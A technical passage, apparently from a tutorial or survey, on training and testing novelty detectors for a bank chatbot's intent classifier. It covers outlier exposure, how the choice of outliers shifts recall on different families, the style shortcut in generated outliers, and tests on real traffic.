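The last region stays at 0.50 with either set or any mixture of them. Even that figure is unreliable, because with 1,000 examples of each kind it is based on only about ten in-scope messages and ten outliers. For rarer text, for example with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.00001, the ideal answer is 0.91, or 0.09 if the two values are swapped. A training set of this size would usually contain no such text, so the detector couldn't learn either answer. If p and q are both zero, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

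The network scores messages unlike any of its training examples by extrapolating from the features it learned in training. If it learned to associate the word "account" with banking requests, it may accept an error log that contains the word.

Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest choosing outliers that cover the whole input space, so that the formula has a value everywhere. Random noise covers it, but they prove that training against uniform noise amounts to ranking inputs by how common they are in the in-scope data. They add that a detector trained to tell photographs from noise is unlikely to learn much about other photographs. Similarly, random strings of words would nominally cover all possible text, but the bank's detector would probably learn from them to recognise gibberish.

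### How the training method changes the score

Several methods from earlier sections have the same ideal target. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal extra class has a probability of 1 − g, and that the energy-margin loss also ranks inputs by g. The uniform-output loss of outlier exposure has a different target, because it combines g with the classifier's uncertainty about which class is right. With K classes, the ideal probability for class y is

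g × c_y + (1 − g)/K

where c_y is the probability that an in-scope text of this kind belongs to class y.

For "Please freeze my account", suppose the three-intent classifier's 0.86 for fraud is the right value of c_y. With the far corpus, g is 0.80, so the largest probability is 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20/3, or 0.75. With the near-scope set, the largest probability is 0.38, only slightly above the 0.33 each intent would get if all three were equally likely.

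This combination can help when the outliers are a poor guide to later novelties, since the score also uses what the classifier has learned about its own classes. But it can also hide the difference between an outlier and an ambiguous input from a known class. Suppose a classifier must name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same everywhere, so a photograph of that side should get equal probabilities for all countries. If poker chips are the outliers, the uniform-output loss trains the classifier to give them equal probabilities too. The classifier's output is then the same for a real coin and a poker chip, although a yes/no detector could easily tell them apart. The bank would have this problem with a message such as "I need help with my account", which could introduce a request for any of the ten intents.

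#### Broad outliers and nearby novelties

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these methods on images. Their outliers came from OpenImages, a general collection from which they used nearly nine million photographs. The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance for an ordinary classifier, a yes/no head trained jointly with a classifier, and outlier exposure:

| In-scope images | Novelties | No outliers | Yes/no head | Outlier exposure |
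|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 76.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 77.5% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 95.3% | 84.6% |

The yes/no head caught nearly all the faces and house numbers, but it missed more of the close novelties than a classifier trained without outliers. In the last row, it accepted 95% of in-scope images and 95.3% of novel ones, so it was no better than chance. The two CIFAR collections have the same small format and similar framing, so the general look that lets a detector separate OpenImages from either one doesn't help it tell the two collections apart. This matches the case of a far corpus and a near-scope novelty in the four-region example.

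What is caught also depends on how the developer scores the classifier's output. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier with an extra class for outliers and scored its output in two ways. The classifier missed 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images when scored by the probability of the extra class, and 55.2% when scored by the largest probability of any known class. On house numbers, the first score did better, missing 2.4% against 7.5% for the second. The second score is high only if a text looks in-scope and also fits one class clearly, so it depends less on the outliers. They recommend it as the safest choice when a developer doesn't know what novelties to expect, which is the case for most chatbots.

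Averaged over five combinations of in-scope images and outliers, the three methods had similar miss rates: 18.9% for the yes/no head, 19.3% for the extra class and 19.5% for outlier exposure. Without outliers, the miss rate was 60.8%. These averages include many far novelties and few close ones, so they hide the failure on CIFAR-100.

### When one family gains and another loses

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured how training on one kind of anomaly affects the detection of others. They compare two detectors, one trained only on normal data and one that also trained on anomalies. Each has its own threshold, set to give the same false-alarm rate. The relative scoring bias is the difference in recall:

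relative scoring bias = recall with outliers − recall without outliers

The value is positive if the outliers improved detection of that kind of anomaly and negative if they worsened it. The measure is useful for comparing outlier sets because it gives a separate number for each family of novelties.

#### A worked case

If the scores follow bell curves, a formula gives the bias directly. Let the in-scope scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let the scores of one family of novelties have mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is μ₀ + 1.645σ₀, and

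recall = 1 − Φ((μ₀ + 1.645σ₀ − μₐ)/σₐ)

The relative scoring bias is this recall for the detector trained with outliers minus the same quantity for the other detector.

Suppose the bank trains on outliers that resemble requests to freeze an account. The following scores are invented, and every family of novelties has a standard deviation of 1:

| | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
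| In-scope: mean, standard deviation | 0, 1 | 0, 1.5 |
| Threshold | 1.65 | 2.47 |
| Account freezes: mean | 1 | 5 |
| Account freezes: recall | 26% | 99% |
| Sports questions: mean | 3 | 2 |
| Sports questions: recall | 91% | 32% |

The bias is +73 percentage points for account freezes and −59 for sports questions. Recall on the sports questions falls because their scores drop and the threshold rises. The threshold rises because some in-scope messages now look like outliers and get higher scores. Even if the sports questions had kept their mean score of 3, the higher threshold would still have lowered recall to 70%.

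#### Shirts, sneakers and trousers

Ye and colleagues tested six detectors on three datasets, which contained pictures of clothing, satellite images of soil and recordings of radio signals. Two of the detectors trained only on normal data. Deep SVDD maps normal examples close to a central point, and an autoencoder learns to reconstruct them. The other four were versions of these two that also train on anomalies. Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier are based on Deep SVDD, while the supervised autoencoder and the autoencoding binary classifier are based on the autoencoder.

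In the clothing experiments, tops were the normal class. The detectors trained on 6,000 tops, and in the single-class tests Deep SAD also trained on 600 pictures of another class. The researchers set each threshold for 5% false alarms and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table compares Deep SVDD, which had no outliers, with Deep SAD trained on three different sets:

| Test class | No outliers | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
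|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Shirts look much like tops, so they are the near-scope outliers here. Training on them made the detector much better at catching pullovers and coats but ruined its detection of boots, which it had caught easily before. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, helped with other footwear and bags and left results for the remaining classes almost unchanged.

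Most of this disappears in an average. With shirts as outliers, mean recall over the eight classes not used as outliers in training rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, even though recall fell on five of them.

Combining shirts and sneakers as outliers kept most of the gains from each. When only a tenth of the outliers were sneakers, the detector still caught 100% of sneakers, but its recall on trousers fell to 5%, lower than with either set alone. Trousers are fairly unlike both shirts and sneakers, and recall on them fell at all three proportions that Ye and colleagues tried.

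The ideal formula can't explain the loss on boots, because there are no boots among the tops or the shirts. Boots fall in the last region of the earlier example, where the score depends on how the detector extrapolates, and Deep SVDD happened to extrapolate well there. Ye and colleagues suggest that outliers close to the normal data change the score more than distant ones do, and so affect unseen anomalies unevenly. A likely reason is that the features that separate shirts from tops don't separate boots from tops.

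The reversal was even sharper on the radio data. With narrowband attacks as outliers, Deep SAD's recall on two kinds of narrowband attack rose from 3% and 2% to 99% and 93%, but recall on wideband attacks fell from Deep SVDD's 99% to 38% and 50%. With wideband attacks as outliers, the detector caught nearly all wideband attacks but still missed at least 94% of narrowband ones.

The soil images showed much the same pattern. The normal class was very damp grey soil, and Deep SAD trained on damp grey soil as the outlier. Recall rose from 67% to 92% on red soil and from 45% to 92% on grey soil, the two unseen classes most similar to the outliers. It fell on the two least similar classes, from 40% to 19% on soil with vegetation and from 96% to 80% on cotton crops. Training instead on red soil, which looks less like the normal class, raised recall on every class. The three detectors based on autoencoders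 did so badly on most of these images that their results add little evidence. The size of the loss depends on the detector as well as the outliers. On clothing, the supervised autoencoder's recall on boots fell from 98% to 90%, a much smaller loss than Deep SAD's.

Measuring such changes takes many examples. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of test examples sufficient for a given accuracy quadruples when the allowed error is halved, and grows steeply as anomalies become rarer. The bound is conservative, since with 10,000 synthetic examples the estimates varied only about twice as much when 1% of the data was anomalous as when 20% was. But a bank that tests each family on ten messages can't tell a real loss of 20 points from chance.

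### Shortcuts from a single feature

A narrow set can also lead the detector to rely on an accidental feature of the outliers. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits and the digit one in any colour were normal. Everything else, such as a green seven, was an anomaly.

A detector trained with letters in all seven colours as outliers reached an AUROC of 98%, even though the letters were not digits. Another detector, trained on real examples of the anomalies it had to find, but only blue ones, reached 75%.

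The 75% includes the blue anomalies, which make up a sixth of the test because there are six colours other than red. If the detector ranked the blue ones perfectly, its average for the other five colours would be 70%.

To see what each detector relied on, Liznerski and colleagues trained a generator to alter an anomaly until the detector accepted it. If the detector had learned the rule, the altered picture should be a red digit or a one. It usually was for the detector trained on letters. For the other detector, a blue zero became roughly normal but a cyan five and a yellow eight did not, which suggests that this detector had mostly learned to reject blue digits.

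The comparison is imperfect because the letters varied in shape as well as colour. But a text detector could take the same kind of shortcut by relying on the length and punctuation of borrowed sentences, or on entity types, as the TACRED classifier probably did.

### When a few outliers are enough

Other experiments suggest that the choice of outliers hardly matters. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained yes/no classifiers to recognise one class of photographs. The outliers were random images from classes that were not in the test.

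On 30 ImageNet classes, taken one at a time, the classifier reached a mean AUROC of 97.7%. The best earlier method, which also used outliers, had reached 85.7%, and a classifier trained with only 64 random images beat it. On CIFAR-10, a plain classifier trained with 128 outliers was competitive with the best methods that used no outliers.

Training on even a single class of outliers often worked well. A classifier trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that aren't cars, although the test contained no beavers. Adding more classes improved the results, much as it had in the 2018 outlier exposure experiments.

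Ruff and colleagues think this works because photographs contain information at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape, so one picture of a beaver can provide many clues about what a car doesn't look like. To test this, they blurred the outliers to remove fine detail. Detection dropped quickly, even with slight blurring.

On handwritten digits, however, which have little fine detail, the hypersphere classifier beat the plain one regardless of the number of outlier classes. On photographs, the hypersphere classifier was better with very few outliers and the plain classifier was better with more. A plain classifier draws a flat boundary in its internal representation and accepts everything on one side, however far away. A hypersphere classifier accepts only what lies close to a central point, so it is more likely to flag an unfamiliar input. AP-OOD, the detector for the news summariser,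 uses a loss of almost the same form as the hypersphere classifier's.

Even a detector with a compact boundary can miss outliers unlike those it was trained on. Ye and colleagues tested six detectors, including the hypersphere classifier. Training on shirts lowered its recall on boots to 27%, compared with 92% for Deep SVDD. The boundary is compact only in the network's internal representation, where the network can still place a boot near the centre.

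The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the same detector can do well on average and badly on one class, such as trousers. Ruff and colleagues mainly used detailed photographs and averaged over all the novel classes, while Ye and colleagues used simpler data and reported each class separately.

### What the diversity theorem guarantees

If one narrow set is risky, the obvious remedy is a more varied one. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, offer a theorem in support of this. It starts from an upper bound on the detector's error in use:

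error in use ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity terms + β

The reducible error shrinks as training succeeds. The complexity terms depend on the kind of network and the number of examples, and β is small if some detector of that kind can do the task well. The shift error is the part that depends on the choice of outliers.

The shift error is the largest disagreement, on the messages that arrive in use, between an ideal detector and any detector that is as accurate as possible on the training data. If the bank's only training outliers are sports questions, one such detector flags everything that isn't about banking, and another flags only sports questions. These two disagree on every message that is about neither banking nor sports.

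If the bank adds recipes to its outliers, a detector that accepts recipes no longer qualifies, so the set of candidates shrinks. The idea of the proof is that the worst remaining candidate can't be worse than the worst original one, so the upper bound can't rise.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every outlier is a real novelty, with no in-scope text among them.
- The more diverse set covers everything that the first set covers and adds new kinds of text.
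- The network is flexible enough to be right about the training outliers and all other novelties at once. The proof relies here on a theorem about approximation, which gives networks arbitrarily close to the ideal rather than an exact match.
- Training succeeds with both sets, so that the other terms are small or unchanged.

Outliers written by a language model often break the first assumption, as many of CoNAL's did. A longer list of generated topics could add both new kinds of novelty and more mislabelled in-scope messages.

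More importantly, the theorem compares upper bounds on error, not the errors themselves. It guarantees that the worst detector training could produce gets no worse, but the detector that training actually produces might get worse. In the clothing results, this happened for a single class. Shirts and sneakers together are more diverse than sneakers alone by the theorem's definition, yet adding shirts reduced recall on trousers from 31% to 5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns overall error, and mean recall did rise, but a bank that cares about one particular family can't rely on the guarantee.

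#### Tests of variety on images

Yao and colleagues also varied the outlier set with CIFAR-100 as the in-scope data. Cutting the number of outlier images while keeping all 1,000 outlier classes changed detection little, but cutting the number of classes while keeping the number of images fixed made every method clearly worse.

Their own method, diverseMix, creates variety by averaging pairs of outlier images, with more weight on the image that the classifier still scores as more familiar. Across six sets of novelties, it lowered the average miss rate at 95% acceptance from 5.4% to 1.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 16.3% to 8.5% for CIFAR-100. Ordinary averaging with random weights gave 4.0% and 12.6%.

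A larger test, with 200 ImageNet classes in scope and the other 800 as outliers, separated near novelties from far ones:

| Training | Misses, near novelties | Misses, far novelties |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, largest probability | 70.4% | 54.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| diverseMix | 59.8% | 48.6% |

Outliers from the same collection as the in-scope images helped the detector only with near novelties, while averaging those outliers helped only with far ones. The benefit of extra variety therefore depended on where the new outliers lay.

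The argument for diverseMix also depends on the assumption that averaging two outliers produces a new kind of novelty. An average of text vectors can fall inside a known intent, as mixtures of in-scope messages sometimes did, and it always stays within the region the outliers span.

#### Pushing outliers towards the boundary

*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DivOE, which makes far outliers harder instead of averaging them. In each training batch, DivOE changes the pixels of a fraction of the outliers in small steps. Each step goes in the direction that increases the outlier loss, which usually makes the classifier more confident about the image. A limit on the total change keeps the image close to the original. The classifier then trains on the altered images and the rest of the batch.

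In the ideal formula, this moves some of q from the far region towards the near-scope one. The earlier calculation suggests that moving even a tenth of q could change the decision about a request to freeze an account.

The paper reports lower average miss rates for DivOE than for the methods it was compared with. In tests by Yao and colleagues, however, DivOE missed more novelties than ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (11.4% against 9.7%) and slightly fewer on CIFAR-100 (18.9% against 19.5%). The benefit may therefore depend a good deal on the set-up.

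The method doesn't transfer directly to text, because one word can't be changed gradually into another the way a photograph of a truck can be altered slightly and still show a truck. OutFlip, which replaces whole words, is a rough equivalent, but in one of its errors, changing a single word produced another supported request instead of an outlier.

### How much of this applies to text?

The ideal formula applies to any kind of input, including text. But nobody can measure p and q for whole sentences, so a developer can only guess which regions an outlier set covers.

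The losses that Ye and colleagues found are probably smaller with a pretrained language model. Their networks were small and trained from scratch on a single normal class. BERT and RoBERTa already represent a sports question very differently from a banking request, and a few hundred near-scope outliers are unlikely to erase that difference completely. The direction of the effect may well be the same, though. In the 2018 experiments, giving extra weight to the hardest outliers slightly worsened the detection of random noise. BERT's detector also did worse on CLINC150 when trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers than with no outliers, so badly chosen outliers can harm text detectors as well as image detectors.

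Whether a few outliers are enough to train a text detector seems to depend on how much the novel texts differ from the normal ones. An encyclopedia sentence differs from a customer's message at several levels, including punctuation, vocabulary, sentence length and topic, so a handful of examples could be very informative. This would fit the result for the news summariser, where eight web texts were enough to detect Reddit posts and dialogues, and the finding that the source of borrowed sentences made little difference in several experiments.

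A request to freeze an account shares nearly all of these features with in-scope messages and differs only in what the customer wants. For novelties like this, text is more like the blurred photographs, and training on 64 random outliers would probably help the detector very little. The high miss rates on near-scope harmful text, even with real outliers from the same source, support this.

For text, the case for variety is therefore stronger than the case for small sets, but the kind of variety matters. In the bank example, a hundred topics from other domains would all fall in the far region, which the detector already handles. Ten unsupported banking requests, such as freezing an account, adding a joint holder or disputing a fee, would cover more of what it misses. The bank should still keep some sports questions and recipes in the set, because they take almost no effort to include, and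 in the clothing experiment a tenth of the outliers was enough to preserve detection of the far class.

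## How can one find what an outlier set failed to teach?

A detector can do well in a test without learning what is out of scope. If customers wrote the bank's in-scope messages and a language model wrote the outliers, the detector may learn only to recognise the language model's style. It would catch nearly all the generated novelties in a test, but it might accept "Please freeze my account" from a real customer. The developer can check for this by having the same language model write in-scope messages and seeing whether the detector rejects them. To find other gaps, the developer can leave out one family of outliers at a time, retrain the detector, and see whether it still catches that family.

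### Recognising the generator instead of the novelty

Text from language models has a recognisable style. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared texts from 27 language models with human writing from ten domains. The researchers used an encoder to turn each text into a vector and measured cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. The average distance was 0.30 between two machine-written texts, 0.47 between two human-written texts and 1.60 between a machine-written text and a human-written one. The encoder's contrastive training may have exaggerated the 1.60.

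They then treated machine-written text as in scope and human text as the novelty. A version of Deep SVDD, one of the detectors in the clothing experiments, reached an AUROC of 98.3%, and 93.4% on text from language models missing from its training data. So the cue that separates machine-written text from human text is strong, and much of it carries over from one language model to another.

Length alone may distinguish generated short messages from real ones. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compares 15,304 queries from a live shopping site with about 118,000 generated ones. The generated queries averaged 17.6 words and the real ones 4.8. Nearly half of the real queries had one or two words, compared with 0.9% of the generated ones. A detector trained on data like this could do well just by counting words. Queries that people wrote for the study averaged 14.3 words, so human-written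 test messages can also differ a lot from real traffic.

Classifiers pick up a generator's style even when it does little to help with the task. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers for film reviews, news topics and spam on real text, generated text or a mix. Those trained on generated text were more confident about new generated text. A classifier's average confidence on 200 such texts correctly showed whether it had been trained on generated text 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a generated outlier set, style also predicts the label, so a detector should be even more likely to use it.

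No published study seems to have measured how much a text novelty detector relies on this cue. The closest evidence comes from fake-news detectors. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, trained RoBERTa on celebrity news and varied who wrote the articles. ChatGPT wrote the machine-written fakes, and it paraphrased real articles to make machine-written real news. The table gives results in percent:

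| Real news in training | Fake news in training | Human fakes caught | Machine fakes caught | Human real news accepted | Machine real news accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 77.9 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| Human | Machine | 12.1 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 19.8 |
| Half each | Machine | 26.2 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 79.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 43.7 | 99.5 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| Half each | Half each | 84.0 | 99.3 | 66.6 | 86.8 |

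The second row matches the usual setup for generated outliers. The detector in that row caught almost every machine-written fake but only 12.1% of the human-written ones. Nine other models trained the same way caught between 1.0% and 19.0% of the human-written fakes. The first row shows that RoBERTa could learn the task from human text.

The detector in the second row relied on more than style. It accepted 19.8% of machine-written real news but only 0.2% of machine-written fakes, and if it had relied on style alone, it would have accepted both at about the same low rate.

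Generating both kinds of text, as Chua and colleagues did for their scope filters, may solve only part of the problem. In this experiment, a detector trained that way still caught fewer than half of the human-written fakes.

Fake news is probably an extreme case, because a fake and a real article can cover the same celebrity in the same format, which leaves few easy cues apart from style. Near-scope banking requests have a similar problem, but a sports question differs from a banking message in so many other ways that style should matter less.

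### In-scope text from the same generator

The developer can check for this shortcut by having the model that wrote the outliers also write 20 messages for each of the bank's ten intents, with the same instructions about style. Someone then removes any that don't fit their intent. If the threshold accepts 95% of real in-scope messages, the detector should flag about ten of the 200 generated ones, and anything from four to 16 could be chance. If it flags 120, it is flagging messages for their style.

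In a stricter version, the language model rewords real customer messages without changing the request. If the detector accepts "I need to change my PIN" and flags "I would like to update my PIN, please", only the wording can explain the difference.

When the rate is high, the developer can add generated in-scope messages to the training data and hold some out for a second check. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) did this for detectors trained on human-written real news and a mix of human and ChatGPT fakes. At first, RoBERTa classified only 24.2% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of real articles as real. With paraphrases in the training data, that share rose to 90.7%, and the share of human-written fakes it caught rose from 78.0% to 84.5%.

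More realistic prompts didn't prevent the problem. Su and colleagues gave ChatGPT the title and description of a human-written fake each time, which raised the similarity between the generated and human-written fakes from 1.2 to 71.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. All ten detectors still caught at least 97.9% of the generated fakes, but none caught more than 78.0% of the human-written ones.

The remedy can also cause more false alarms on human text. In a similar comparison by Su, Cardie and Nakov, both detectors trained on an equal mix of human and machine fakes. When half of the real articles in training were paraphrases, the detector wrongly flagged 33% of human-written real articles, compared with 19% when all the real articles were human-written. Part of the gain on human-written fakes may therefore come from flagging more human text, whether real or fake. After adding generated messages,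 the bank should reset its threshold on real customer messages before comparing the two detectors.

It also helps to test the detector on novelties from a second language model. If recall drops sharply, the detector has learned something specific to the first model. If it doesn't drop, the style cue may have carried over to the second model's text, as it did in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues. Only human-written novelties can show whether the detector relies on such a cue. Bank staff who haven't seen the outliers could write a few hundred, ideally after reading some real messages so that theirs are about as short.

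A developer could look for the available cues with a step from *UNMASK* (2026), which finds shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads small batches of unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each with a true-or-false test that a program can run. For the bank, the patterns might be "has more than 12 words" or "begins with 'Could you'". If a pattern holds for 70% of the outliers and 5% of the in-scope messages, the developer can rewrite the prompt and regenerate the outliers. Fence's discriminator looks for similar cues during generation.

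Hiding the cues from the detector is less attractive. When Su and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on text features that didn't differ between human and machine fakes, it caught more human-written fakes (53.9% instead of 47.3%) but accepted fewer human-written real articles (71.5% instead of 77.1%).

### Leaving out one family at a time

Even a detector that ignores style may catch only the kinds of novelty in its training data. The developer can test for this with the outliers already to hand:

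1. Sort the outliers into families by what the customer wants, and keep near-duplicates in the same family.
2. Remove one family, retrain the detector, and reset the threshold to accept 95% of held-out in-scope messages.
3. Measure recall on human-written messages from the missing family.
4. Put the family back and repeat with the next one.

The numbers in this table are invented. Both columns use the same human-written test messages.

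| Family | Recall with the family in training | Recall with the family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 100% | 99% |
| Sports and general knowledge | 99% | 97% |
| Recipes and travel | 99% | 98% |
| Pasted text and error logs | 97% | 90% |
| Mortgages and insurance | 95% | 84% |
| Unsupported account requests | 81% | 22% |
| **Average** | **95%** | **82%** |

The detector's recall averages 82% across six families it has never seen, but it is only 22% on unsupported account requests, the novelties that a bank's customers are most likely to send. If these requests made up 60% of novelties in use, and the other five families shared the rest equally, overall recall would be about 51%.

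The 22% is a warning about near-scope requests that nobody thought to include, such as adding a joint holder. It isn't a forecast for requests to freeze an account, because the final detector would train on all six families. If recall were low in both columns, more outliers of the same kind might not help much, and the bank might need a better encoder or more clearly defined intents. A third column for a detector trained without outliers would give each family's relative scoring bias.

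*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) runs similar tests, treating whole intents as novelties, including warranty questions to a mattress seller's chatbot. In another dataset, it holds out all three reminder intents (setting, cancelling and showing) together. This matters because training on requests to cancel a reminder already gives a detector much of what it needs to catch requests to set one.

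*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) divides the data by source instead. It trains classifiers for malicious prompts on all but one of its datasets, tests them on the remaining one, and repeats this for each dataset. The bank could do the same by leaving out everything that came from one generation prompt or one language model.

Doing both is worthwhile because removing a topic leaves the generator's style in the training data. If one language model wrote all six families, a detector that recognises its style will also catch generated examples of the missing family, and the whole table could show recall near 100%. The third step therefore uses human-written messages.

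### Choosing settings without the test novelties

Test novelties are no longer unseen once the developer uses them to choose the threshold or the loss weight λ. The chosen settings will suit those particular novelties, and some of the apparent improvement will be luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true recall of 80%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 100 novelties. The highest measured recall would be about 87%, purely by chance. Reusing the same 100 novelties for every setting would usually reduce this overestimate but not remove it.

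The developer can set the threshold using only in-scope messages, but can't use them to tell whether a larger loss weight improves detection. The developer can choose the weight by leaving out other families. When account requests are the test family, for example, the developer removes each of the remaining five in turn, picks the weight with the best recall on the removed families, and only then tests on account requests.

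A separate tuning set is a weaker safeguard when it comes from the same source as the test set. Larson and colleagues used different out-of-scope requests for tuning and testing, but collected both in the same effort. Their threshold may therefore work better on the kinds of novel requests in their test than on those another chatbot would receive. Abbas and colleagues created a related problem by naming the topic of the test data in their prompts.

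Reporting results at several thresholds helps too. Zaera and colleagues varied how many messages their small classifier passed on to Llama. On messages from their own chatbot, the fine-tuned system's F1 stayed between 85.0% and 85.7%, so the number passed on hardly mattered. Without fine-tuning, F1 ranged from 74.8% to 83.1%.

### Sample size and base rates

A test with no misses doesn't mean that the detector misses nothing. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when

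p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A detector that catches all 300 novelties in a test could still have a miss rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit. If the 300 novelties come from six families of 50, catching all 50 in one family still allows a miss rate of nearly 6% for that family. With ten messages per family, the limit is 26%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the novel texts in the test resemble those the detector will receive in use. Rewordings of the same request are not independent, so 300 rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten trials than to 300.

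When 2% of the bank's traffic is novel, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate is wrong in most of its flags. In every 1,000 messages, it flags 18 novel messages and 49 in-scope ones, so about 27% of its flags are right. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8% for half of the flags to be right.

The same detector would look much better on a typical test set, simply because more of the messages are novel:

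| Messages | Share that are novel | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's traffic (invented) | 2% | 27% |
| CLINC150's standard test set | 18% | 80% |
| Equal numbers of both | 50% | 95% |
| Powerplay11, a gaming chatbot's test set | 68% | 97% |

The bank should therefore estimate how common novelties are in its own traffic before promising that most flags will be correct. Flags can be wrong fairly often if the bank responds only by asking the customer to rephrase, but not if it ends the conversation.

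### CLINC150's out-of-scope requests as a test

CLINC150 is a good test for the style shortcut because people wrote both its in-scope and its out-of-scope requests. Larson and colleagues also lowercased all the text and removed the punctuation at the end of sentences. If a detector trained on generated outliers has learned to flag polished sentences, it will probably miss many of the out-of-scope requests.

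Some of the out-of-scope requests were mistakes by crowd workers who were trying to write a request for one of the 150 intents. The rest came from prompts about topics that the researchers found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Each prompt supplied at most four requests, which makes the set more varied. The researchers put all the requests from one prompt in the same split (training, tuning or test), and did the same with each worker's in-scope requests.

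New splits can lose this protection. Xu and colleagues divided the dataset 6:1:3 in their 2026 work on drawing boundaries without outliers. Unless such a split keeps each worker's requests together, near-copies can end up in both training and test data.

The standard test has 1,000 out-of-scope requests, according to the dataset's repository, Clinc's *oos eval*. That is enough to measure a recall of 60% to within about three percentage points. But the requests all have the same label, "out of scope", so a developer who wants recall by family has to sort them into families first.

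The set is less informative about a single-domain chatbot. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses the same out-of-scope requests to test a general assistant and separate assistants for banking, credit cards, work and travel. Only about four in 100 of these requests concern banking, so the test set probably has around 40 that are close to a banking assistant's scope. Even if a detector caught all 40, its true miss rate on such requests could still be 7%. A detector could also miss every one of them and have an overall recall of 96%.

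CLINC150 also can't show how often real customers make out-of-scope requests or what those requests are. It has been public since 2019, so recent language models were probably trained on it, and the outliers they generate might partly reproduce the test.

### Tests on real traffic

Real traffic is the best test, but few researchers can use or share it. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) relies mainly on public benchmarks because production logs are confidential and generally unavailable.

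*HINT3* (2020) is an exception. It contains in-scope and out-of-scope queries that three live chatbots received over 15 days, and it reports a significant gap between performance on crowdsourced data and on these queries. Zaera and colleagues used it in 2025 to compare their two-stage system with an earlier method by Arora and colleagues that runs a language model twice. The table gives results in percent:

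| Chatbot | Two-stage: in-scope accuracy | Two-stage: novelties caught | Earlier method: in-scope accuracy | Earlier method: novelties caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 75.9 | 84.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |
| Curekart | 83.0 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
| Powerplay11 | 55.7 | 74.8 | 41.1 | 95.0 |

On Powerplay11, the earlier method had the higher F1 (73.9% against 71.0%), although it got fewer than half of the in-scope messages right. Its F1 was higher because about 68% of the test messages were out of scope. The same method would be a very poor choice for a chatbot where 2% of messages are novel.

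Neither system trained on novelties that a language model invented. Fence did train on generated off-topic queries, but its test had only 46 real ones. It caught about 22 of them, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 34% to 62%.

A related result shows that generated tests can be badly misleading. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a production system that retrieves articles to answer users' questions. In tests on generated queries, over 90% appeared to need a language model's help to find the right article, compared with 27.8% of real queries from the same system. The real queries averaged seven words and were often just keywords that matched an article directly, while the generated ones averaged ten to 20 words and used a wider vocabulary.

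Once its chatbot is live, the bank can label a sample of its own messages. The sample has to include messages the detector accepted, because misses occur only among those. If 2% of traffic is novel and recall is 90%, only two of the 933 messages accepted out of every 1,000 would be novel, so a random sample of 300 accepted messages would contain none about half the time. If recall were only 50%, the chance of finding none would be about 4%. A sample of this size can therefore reveal poor recall but is too small to confirm that recall is high. The developer can look for more misses among accepted messages that scored just below the threshold, although those alone can't give an unbiased estimate of the miss rate.
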